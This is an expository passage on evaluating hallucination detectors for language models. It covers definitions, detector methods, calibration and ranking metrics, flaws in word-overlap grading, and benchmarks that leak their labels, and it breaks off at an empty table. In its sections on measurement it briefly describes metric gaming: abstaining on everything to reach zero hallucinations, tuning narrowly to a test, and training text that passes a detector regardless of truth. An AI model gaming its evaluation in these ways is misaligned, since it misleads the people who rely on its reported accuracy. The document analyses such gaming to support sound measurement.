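# Evaluating hallucination detectors: calibration, gaming, and the cost in unanswered questions

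## What a hallucination detector does and how its use is scored

In AI research, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They can state a made-up date as fluently as a real one. A hallucination detector is any method that scores how likely an answer is to be a hallucination. An intervention is what people then do with the score, or with the model, to reduce hallucination. For example, a company might withhold suspect answers, flag them for the reader, or retrain the model.

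A drop in false statements does not by itself show that an intervention has worked. The system may have got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or it may be answering fewer questions. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model can reach zero hallucinations by refusing every question on which it is not certain, which also makes it practically useless.

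### What counts as a hallucination

When researchers at OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It then gave three wrong dates for his birthday. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses this case to illustrate its definition of hallucinations as plausible but false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that the falsehood is confident. Yona and colleagues likewise count only unhedged errors as hallucinations, and treat an error with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the reader to consider.

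All of these definitions compare a statement with the world. Often, though, the user has supplied a document and wants an answer that sticks to it. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A claim is a hallucination if it contradicts the document, misreads it or goes beyond what it can confirm.

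A sentence can meet one standard and fail the other. If a summary of a discharge letter mentions a penicillin allergy and the letter has nothing about allergies, the statement is unsupported, even if the patient is allergic. Conversely, if a model copies an error from its source, the statement is supported but false. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test detectors, call the first standard factuality and the second source faithfulness. They warn that detector scores from tests with different targets are not directly comparable, even when both tests are called hallucination detection.

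Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, go further and define hallucination without reference to truth, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked for the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. This is out of date but not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. If the model is then given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where, according to the document, they took place, answering Paris is a hallucination, even though the Games were in Paris. The distinction is useful to developers because more knowledge fixes outdated answers but not hallucinations. The definition is awkward to apply, though, since outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced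 models have trained on it.

### How detectors arrive at a score

The simplest detectors use token probabilities. A model draws each token from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to put a high probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability may spread thinly over many professions, and whatever comes next is close to a guess. For a sentence of J tokens, each with probability p, the detector computes the average surprise:

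score = −(1/J) Σ log p

Dividing by J stops long sentences from looking suspect merely because they are long. An alternative to this average is the largest single value of −log p in the sentence, since one improbable token, such as a year or surname, can contain the whole error. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also divide by length and admit that doing so has little theoretical justification. They identify a more serious flaw as well, which is that probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so uncertainty about wording looks like uncertainty about the fact.

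Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, and the simple substitute is to ask the model how sure it is. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, prompted models for a best guess and a confidence between 0% and 100%, and found that the models consistently overstated their confidence. The reported values are also coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence reports from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, against 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Coarse scores produce ties, and a detector cannot rank tied answers. A related method, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer along with others it has generated, asks whether the proposed answer is true, and uses the probability of the reply "true" as the confidence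 score.

Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. They should mostly agree if the model learned the fact in training, and vary if it is making something up. Manakul and colleagues drew 20 extra responses to each prompt and had a language model judge, one response at a time, whether it supported the sentence under test. A "yes" counts 0, a "no" counts 1, anything else counts 0.5, and the average is the score. A sentence with 15 "no" judgments and 5 "yes" judgments would score 0.75. For short answers, it is enough to count how often each answer appears. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and found that the more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct.

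Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, combines repeated sampling with a fix for the wording problem. It has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the question from the same model. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A language model does the checking, comparing each new answer with one member of every existing group and opening a new group if none matches.
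3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups C:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

When token probabilities are unavailable, a "discrete" version sets P(C) to the share of samples in group C. One question in the paper is what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, which a model sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). If six of ten samples give the first answer and four give the second, however they are worded, the entropy is −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4), or about 0.67 using natural logarithms. Ten samples with the same meaning would give 0, and ten samples with ten different meanings would give about 2.30. For a whole paragraph, the procedure first splits the text into separate claims, writes questions that each claim might answer, and samples answers to those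 questions.

Over 30 pairings of model and task, grouping considerably raised the average AUROC of entropy, from 0.691 to 0.790 (AUROC measures ranking, with 0.5 as chance and 1.0 as perfect). But grouping can also separate answers that agree. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly reported a hallucination. The more serious gap, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method targets only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing with the random seed. A model that has learned a popular misconception and repeats it every time gets an entropy of zero. All agreement methods share this weakness because they use consistency as a proxy for truth.

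Probes look inside the model. While it processes text, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict errors from those numbers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use one of the simplest forms:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output estimates the chance that the token belongs to a fabricated name, date, citation or similar item, and the item's score is the highest score among its tokens. The probe runs while the model writes, so it adds almost no computation and can interrupt a sentence halfway.

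Labelling the data is the main expense. Obeso and colleagues had another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, search the web and mark each item as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with its labels on 84% of a sample of 50 items. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. The researchers trained probes on these labels and tested them against labels made in much the same way, so labelling errors affect both the training and the scores. Probes can also lose accuracy when the type of question changes. Those trained only on short trivia answers did less well on long texts, though those trained on long texts did well on trivia.

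The last kind of detector is the checker, which takes a document and a claim and estimates the probability that the document supports the claim. A large language model can be prompted to do this, but it gets expensive when an answer contains dozens of claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model (770 million parameters) that matched GPT-4's accuracy at this task for one four-hundredth of the cost. Its training data came from GPT-4, which was instructed to write realistic factual errors. The FaithLens model, ten times as large, also explains its verdicts. In training, it received one reward for a correct verdict and another if its explanation led a weaker model to the correct verdict. If the document is wrong, a checker will approve claims that repeat the error.

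### SimpleQA, and the different ways of not answering

Researchers need questions with known answers to grade any of these methods on factual questions. SimpleQA, a set used throughout this field, contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released it in 2024. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time, and a second person had to reach the same answer independently. The writers also kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. The set is therefore deliberately hard, and a model's error rate on it is a poor guide to its error rate in everyday use. After a third person had answered 1,000 of the questions, the team estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty.

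A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers abstention, where the model or system gives no answer, for example by outputting "I don't know". It also covers some evasive answers, which avoid being wrong by being vague, trivial, off the point or hedged throughout. One example in the grading instructions is a question about how many citations a paper has, with 120,000 as the reference answer. "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. However, a wrong name still counts as incorrect when hedged, and a hedged right answer still counts as correct. This grading works because every question has one short answer to check against. A model can be evasive more easily in a long reply, because a paragraph of safe trivia lowers the share of false statements without telling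 the reader anything useful.

Models abstain from some requests for safety reasons. For example, developers train them to decline to help make a weapon, whether or not they know how. These refusals are a separate subject with its own tests. The abstentions that matter for hallucination are those where the model doesn't have the answer, or where a detector's output suggests that it doesn't.

Raw refusal counts can mix admissions of ignorance with refusals made for other reasons. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and counted any reply without a readable choice as a refusal. Most refusals came from questions about a specific word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a Harry Potter chapter, and in most of those the model was declining to reproduce copyrighted text. That refusal rate is therefore a poor measure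 of how often models admit ignorance.

An abstention is a mistake, called a false refusal, if the same model could have answered the question correctly. When a detector withholds an answer the model has already written, a researcher can check whether that answer was correct. When the model has been trained to abstain, there is no withheld answer to check, so the researcher has to find out what the model answered before that training.

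### Measuring the detector

A detector and the intervention built on it need separate measurements. Two properties determine how well a detector's scores indicate which answers are wrong. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers, so 80% of all answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

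AUROC measures discrimination. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and some papers write AUC.) Pick one wrong answer and one correct answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the detector finds the wrong one more suspect, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(wrong answer scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

For calibration the usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin, take the gap between the share of answers that are correct and the average confidence, and weight it by n, the number of answers in the bin:

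ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share correct − average confidence|

The result depends somewhat on how many bins the researcher chooses. The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²

Lower is better for both. A model minimises its expected Brier score by reporting its actual confidence, so overstating it doesn't help. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875. Of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the best two scored 0.103. Five scored above 0.1875, so their confidence figures were less useful than a random guesser's 25%.

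A detector can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and reports 70% confidence every time has an ECE of zero. But because every answer has the same score, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes this about constant confidence. If the model instead reports 25% on every right answer and 15% on every wrong one, its AUROC is a perfect 1.0, but its ECE is poor, at 0.57. The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on both calibration and ranking. In this example it is better for the constant confidence (0.21) than for the perfect ranking (0.40).

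Discrimination matters more than calibration for withholding answers, though not necessarily for other uses. Bad calibration is fairly easy to fix afterwards, because a researcher can relabel the confidence scale using a sample of graded answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) applied this kind of correction to stated confidence and reduced its ECE from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The AUROC stayed at 0.53–0.60, because it depends only on the order of the answers, which relabelling does not change.

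### Measuring the intervention

Withholding turns a graded score into a yes or no. The operator sets a threshold, and the system abstains on every answer more suspect than that. Suppose there are N questions, the system answers A of them, and W of those answers are wrong. Then:

coverage = A/N

risk = W/A

overall error rate = W/N = coverage × risk

Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The overall error rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those left unanswered. Many papers call this the hallucination rate, but it is often misleading because it falls whenever coverage falls.

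For example, a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and a detector withholds 40 of the answers, 24 of which are wrong. For comparison, the table also includes a system that withholds 40 answers at random and one with a perfect detector.

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Risk | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 70 | 30 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
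| Detector withholds 40 | 54 | 6 | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Random choice withholds 40 | 42 | 18 | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Perfect detector withholds 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The detector lowers risk from 30% to 10%, but it also withholds 16 of the 70 correct answers, which become false refusals. The random system has no skill, so its risk stays at 30%, yet its overall error rate drops from 30% to 18%. A company could truthfully report that drop as a 40% cut in hallucinations. Withholding 40 answers at random is therefore enough to achieve half of the real detector's 24-point improvement in overall error rate.

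If the detector issues only two scores, "suspect" and "fine", the same counts also give its AUROC. Pairing each of the 30 wrong answers with each of the 70 right ones gives 2,100 pairs. In 1,296 of them the wrong answer is marked suspect and the right one fine. Another 708 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354)/2,100, or about 0.79. A detector can therefore have a respectable-looking AUROC even when using it loses nearly a quarter of the correct answers.

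Published results show the same pattern. When Wei and colleagues ran the models of 2024 on SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got 60.8% of all questions wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% and got 36.1% wrong. On overall error rate Claude looks far better, by about 25 points. The risks are much closer, at roughly 61% and 56%. Withholding GPT-4o's answers at random until it too covered 65% of the questions would bring its overall error rate to about 40%, so some 21 of the 25 points come from answering less. (The comparison is also slightly unfair to GPT-4o, given how the question writers chose their questions.)

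Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trace the problem to how a single score counts abstentions. The overall error rate treats an abstention like a correct answer, while plain accuracy treats it like a wrong one. They therefore measure coverage and risk separately. The pair of values from one threshold, or from one trained model, is called an operating point. Moving the threshold produces a curve of operating points, whereas a model that has learned to abstain usually has only one. To compare two methods fairly, the researcher matches their coverage by adjusting the threshold until both answer the same share of questions, and then compares their risks.

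Work on probes shows why a detector's own score cannot replace a score for how it is used. The best probe of Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long texts from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They then used such a probe on SimpleQA to stop the model mid-answer whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. The remaining answers were more often correct, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They concluded that the method was not yet practical for users who expect help as well as accuracy.

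All of these measures become less trustworthy once someone has a reason to improve the scores. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for. Bang and colleagues name this as a pitfall for hallucination benchmarks, where a developer can tune a model narrowly to the test. If the target is a low overall error rate, the easiest way to reach it is to abstain more. Risk is harder to game, but a system can still lower it by answering only the easiest questions. If the target is the detector's own score, training may produce text that passes the detector whether or not the text is true.

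## Detectors graded by word overlap: the 2025 re-evaluation

Computing a detector's AUROC requires labeling every answer in the test as right or wrong. People do this most reliably, but a test can contain thousands of answers, so most researchers use a program that compares each answer with a reference answer. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. People labeled the answers in only six of them. LLM judges (language models that grade another model's answers) were used in 26, and measures of word overlap in 19. Researchers checked the grader against human labels in only 14 of the 61 papers with automated grading.

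### How ROUGE labels an answer

ROUGE is a family of word-overlap measures that dates from 2004, when its purpose was to assess summaries. It is cheap, and it gives the same result every time. The version common in detector studies, ROUGE-L, finds the longest run of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then combines the shared words as a proportion of the answer (precision) and as a proportion of the reference (recall):

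ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

The researcher picks a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, and labels every answer below it a hallucination.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give an example of how grading by word overlap goes wrong. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's twelve words matches the reference, so it scores 2/13, or about 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, any answer of six words or more fails, even if it is correct.

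Grading by word overlap can also mark a wrong answer as correct. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes" when the reference answer was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the answer scores 0.5 and passes.

Word overlap suited older question-answering systems better, because researchers trained those systems on answers in the same format as the references. Chat models often reply in full sentences, even when asked to be brief.

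### What changed when a language model did the grading

Janiak and colleagues tested how much the grading method changes detectors' scores. They gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, questions from three standard sets: NQ-Open (3,610 real Google queries), TriviaQA (3,842 trivia questions) and SQuAD (4,150 questions). For each question they drew ten samples for the detectors that need them, plus one low-temperature answer to grade. They labelled that answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and compared the detectors' AUROCs under the two sets of labels.

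The two graders gave the models very different accuracy scores. When the prompt contained no examples of the desired format, Mistral got 7.8% of NQ-Open questions right according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. The graders therefore disagreed on at least 31% of the answers.

Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to test which grader was more accurate. Janiak and colleagues deliberately picked answers on which the two graders disagreed. Of the answers ROUGE marked as hallucinations, 40% were hallucinations according to the human labels, compared with 74% for the judge. Both graders caught about 96% of the actual hallucinations. This selection is useful for studying how ROUGE fails, but the percentages do not describe either grader's performance on ordinary answers.

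The table gives AUROCs for NQ-Open, without examples in the prompt. Perplexity ranks answers by average surprise per token. Length-normalised entropy measures how uncertain the model is across its samples, without grouping them by meaning. Eigenscore measures how much the model's activations vary between samples, while eRank and LogDet measure how spread out the activations are within one answer. The method in the last row uses only length, treating longer answers as more suspect.

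| Score | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 | 0.605 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Eigenscore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
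| Answer length alone | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Janiak and colleagues report relative drops of up to 45.9% for perplexity and 30.4% for Eigenscore, both for Mistral on this one dataset. These percentages make the drops look larger because they are calculated by dividing by the new, lower score instead of the original. Perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is 26.8 points, or 31.5% of its original score. Eigenscore fell by 20.4 points, or 23.4%. Even the corrected percentages are not very informative, because a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5 rather than zero. Perplexity's lead over chance shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, so it lost about three-quarters of its apparent skill, while Eigenscore lost a little over half.

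Averaged over the three datasets, all six detectors scored lower for Mistral when the judge, rather than ROUGE, graded the answers, but for Llama three fell and three rose. The paper therefore overstates its results when it concludes that performance drops steeply "across all methods". Semantic entropy held up best, falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rising slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, for Llama. Putting five sample answers in the prompt narrowed most of the gaps between the two sets of scores, probably because the models then copied the short format that ROUGE rewards.

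The order of the detectors changed as well. For Mistral, the correlation between the ROUGE-based and judge-based AUROCs of the detectors and length measures was 0.55, so one set accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the other. Relying on ROUGE could have misled Janiak and colleagues about eRank, a new detector they had adapted themselves. It looked like the best of the six on NQ-Open for both models under ROUGE, but was mediocre under the judge.

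The researchers counted answers that the judge marked "refuse" as hallucinations. This remains a weakness in the judge's labels, because a detector could earn credit for flagging "I don't know". It affected 447 of the 4,150 Llama answers on SQuAD.

### Why answer length does so well

Under ROUGE labels, answer length alone beat all six detectors on average, with an AUROC of 0.790 for Llama and 0.908 for Mistral. Much of this result is circular, because ROUGE tends to mark long answers as wrong, so length predicts the label. Janiak and colleagues also showed that padding raises the scores. When they repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, an AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although this added no information.

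When the judge graded the answers, length still averaged 0.644 for Mistral, ahead of four of the six detectors. With examples in the prompt, the average length of ten samples reached 0.713, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. So some of the signal is real, because wrong answers do tend to be longer. In one experiment, the median wrong answer was nearly three times as long as the median correct one.

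Models may ramble when they don't know the answer, and every extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Janiak and colleagues tried to test the second explanation by asking for longer answers. Accuracy fell from 69.7% when the prompt asked for brevity to 60.4% when it asked for detail. They read this as evidence that length contributes to error, though in their appendix they argue that length is a consequence of other processes and not a direct cause. The experiment can't settle whether length itself causes errors, since asking for detail also changes what a model talks about. It does show that length is a fragile signal of error, because right and wrong answers had the same average length when the prompt asked for detail, and length no longer distinguished them.

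Answer length alone can also predict errors on other tasks. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) graded eight models by exact match, which does not penalise length as ROUGE does. Length alone reached AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where hard problems produce long workings, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and details of the query raised that only to 0.858.

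An elaborate detector may therefore be measuring length indirectly. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and semantic entropy's was 0.44 and 0.63. Althoubi found the same with a detector that counts hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait". For one model, its AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.807 to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, once he removed the effect of length.

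### When the detector and the grader share a bias

The ROUGE case is one example of a more general problem that Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) describe in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. A grader's mistakes affect a detector's AUROC differently depending on whether those mistakes are related to the detector's scores.

Suppose first that they are unrelated. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share marked wrong that really are wrong. The equation that Santilli and colleagues derive then simplifies to:

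measured AUROC = ½ + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − ½)

If a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will score about 0.74. The same factor applies to every detector, so the better one still scores higher as long as a + b is above 1 and there is enough data.

That protection disappears if the detector and the grader share a bias. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with half of each group long and half short. A detector that flags answers only for being long has a true AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. But if the grader marks every long answer wrong and grades the short ones properly, it marks 50 answers right, all short, and 150 wrong, 100 of them long. Given one answer marked right and one marked wrong, the detector agrees with the grader two-thirds of the time and ties otherwise, so its measured AUROC is 0.83.

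A perfect detector, which scores every wrong answer 1 and every right answer 0, also measures 0.83 on these labels, so they can't be used to distinguish it from a worthless one. The perfect detector loses points because a third of the answers marked wrong are long, correct answers, which it scores 0.

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using seven graders, eight detectors, four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The detectors' ranking changed with the grader. Scoring answers by length alone was competitive when the grader measured word overlap or a similar kind of closeness to the reference, but came last when the grader was a language model.

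Bad labels also affect detectors trained on them. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on word-overlap labels and another on labels from an LLM judge. The first probe's scores had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with answer length, while the second's had none. The first probe had apparently learned the word-overlap metric's bias along with whatever it learned about truth.

Under an LLM judge, length seems to do worse in Santilli and colleagues' results than in those of Janiak and colleagues, where it still beat several detectors. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which probably left less variation in length for a detector to use. Either way, a length baseline from one paper can't be used as the baseline for another.

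### How far to trust an LLM judge

Both groups recommend LLM judges over word overlap, and the evidence supports this recommendation. Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.80 to 0.85 against the individual annotators, close to the annotators' agreement with one another. ROUGE-L scored about 0.2 at a threshold of 0.3 and zero at 0.5.

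The advantage also holds, less strongly, for answers that should stick to a supplied document. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined six families of hallucination metrics, from word overlap to trained classifiers and GPT-4 as judge, across 37 models and four datasets. The metrics mostly correlated weakly with each other. In the comparison with human labels, which did not include ROUGE, GPT-4 agreed with people best. Its weighted F1 averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 depending on the dataset, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for random guessing, so it is far from interchangeable with a person. A classifier trained on dialogue data did well on one dialogue benchmark but no better than chance on another dataset.

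Kulkarni and colleagues also noticed that Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. One metric based on similarity to the source text gave these models low scores, while GPT-4 gave them high scores. So whether abstention looks like a failure or a success can depend on the grader.

Newer judges agree with people more often, but their errors still tend to go in one direction. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label as human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers from four leading models, and ranked the models in the same order. It scored all four slightly higher than the annotators did, by 2.0 percentage points for its own answers and 0.9 to 1.5 for the others. That difference is too small to prove favouritism. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, was too strict. It agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but 10.8% were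 correct answers it marked wrong, and only 0.9% were wrong answers it marked correct. As a result, it put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% by the human count.

Bias like this distorts the evaluation most when it is correlated with the detector's scores. For instance, if a strict judge rejects correct but vague answers, a detector that penalises vagueness will look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues warn of a more direct link when the same language model acts as judge and as part of the detector, since both are then likely to make the same mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes using one model to label the training data and a different one to label the test data, which is only a partial precaution because two language models can still make the same mistakes.

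A judge's accuracy is also not enough to predict how well it will rank detectors. Ilia and Aziz compared seven detectors using human labels and then a range of automated judges. Judges of almost equal quality produced noticeably different rankings. The best detectors' scores fell most. For Llama 8B on TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 on human labels, but averaged 0.81 with the judges that agreed well with people. Some of this is expected, because even random errors pull scores towards 0.5, which lowers the highest scores most, and a detector in first place can only move down. But random errors would not lead similar judges to favour different detectors, except by chance in small samples. Chance may have played a part here, since Ilia and Aziz had only about 100 answers for each combination of model and question set.

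In the 2025 re-evaluation, ROUGE-L was among the three best graders for Llama 8B on TriviaQA when the threshold was 0.1 instead of 0.3 or more. Word overlap can still work if the threshold suits the length of the answers, but a researcher needs human labels to check whether it does.

### A length-only baseline and a human-checked sample

The easiest control is to score every answer by its length, compute the AUROC on the same labels, and report it beside the detector's. Althoubi recommends this for any new detector, because one that does no better than length may be measuring only length. The baseline has to come from the same models, prompts and questions as the detector's result. In his data, the length baseline's AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 when he moved from the original benchmark to others.

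A detector that beats answer length overall may still depend partly on length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) checks for this by comparing answers of similar length. Its detector had AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 in each quarter of the answers by length, so length can't explain most of its performance. The AUROC dropped to 0.865 in the longest tenth, though that figure is uncertain because it comes from only 31 answers. *The First Token Knows* (2026) instead reports the correlation between score and length after controlling for whether the answer was correct. The correlation nearly vanished on one question set but stayed at around −0.18 for two of the three models on TriviaQA. If the grader that labels answers as correct penalises length, controlling for its labels will hide some of the detector's dependence on length.

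Detectors sometimes pass these checks. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% in the longest, yet the detectors' scores did not consistently depend on length.

None of this repairs wrong labels, so people also need to grade a random sample of the answers. A set chosen for disagreements, like the 200 answers in the study by Janiak and colleagues, shows how a grader fails but not how often. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to use a random sample to estimate how often a judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones. Researchers can use those two rates to correct a model's measured accuracy, but not a detector's AUROC, which also depends on which answers the judge got wrong and how the detector scored them. Ilia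 and Aziz therefore recommend also computing each detector's AUROC on the human labels and checking whether the automated labels rank the detectors the same way. In their experiments, about 100 human-labelled answers per setting were enough to tell good graders from bad ones, though separating two detectors with similar scores would take more.

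## Detector benchmarks whose construction gives the label away

A benchmark can mislead even if every label in it is correct. Researchers need both true and false answers to test a detector, and a quick way to get them is to take true answers from an existing dataset and have a language model write false ones. A detector can then score well by recognizing which answers the model wrote, even if it can't tell whether an answer is true.

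### Prewritten answers and teacher forcing

In *HaluEval* (2023), a widely used benchmark, ChatGPT wrote the false answers on instruction, and a filter then selected the difficult ones. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example with a question about which city two New York skyscrapers are in. The false answer is a complete sentence that places them in Albany. If the true answers were mostly short names, a detector could do well just by flagging complete sentences.

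Probes need the model's activations for each answer. For a prewritten answer, researchers get them by teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the answer's tokens so that it processes each one as if it had generated it. The model might never have produced that answer itself, so a probe trained on such data may learn to recognise text the model wouldn't write, which doesn't help it detect the model's own mistakes.

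### The controls in PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure how much detectors' scores are inflated when a benchmark's construction gives the label away. They ran 22 detectors on Llama 3.3 70B with six datasets, and a few of the detectors on 11 other open models. They classified four datasets as teacher-forced: HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions) and a set of legal questions. They classified the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as live, meaning that a model answered freely and the labels were added afterwards.

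The description of the teacher-forced data is inconsistent. In some places the model processes a question followed by one answer, but in others the prompt contains both the true and the false answer, marked as such, which would give the label away completely. Paired data doesn't require this, because a researcher can show the detector one answer at a time.

The controls have four steps.

1. Compute a score from text alone, with no access to the model. It measures how similar the wording of an answer is to the reference answer, giving rare words more weight.
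2. Compare each detector's AUROC with that of the text-only score. If the two are within 0.05 of each other, treat the detector's result as a product of the benchmark.
3. For any AUROC above 0.85, resample the test answers 1,000 times to get a confidence interval. Also shuffle the labels 30 times to check that the AUROC then falls to about 0.5.
4. Rerun one detector on HaluEval's questions with answers that the model writes itself.

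The text-only score has an advantage over a real detector because it uses the reference answer. A high value shows that false answers are worded differently from the references, but not that a detector could exploit the difference after seeing only one answer. A text classifier trained on the same answers, without the references, would be a fairer control.

### What the results support

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses the differences between activations at four layers. SAPLMA, from 2023, uses the activations of the answer's last token at one layer. "Activation variance" is a probe trained on how much the activations vary across ten sampled answers.

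| Score | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
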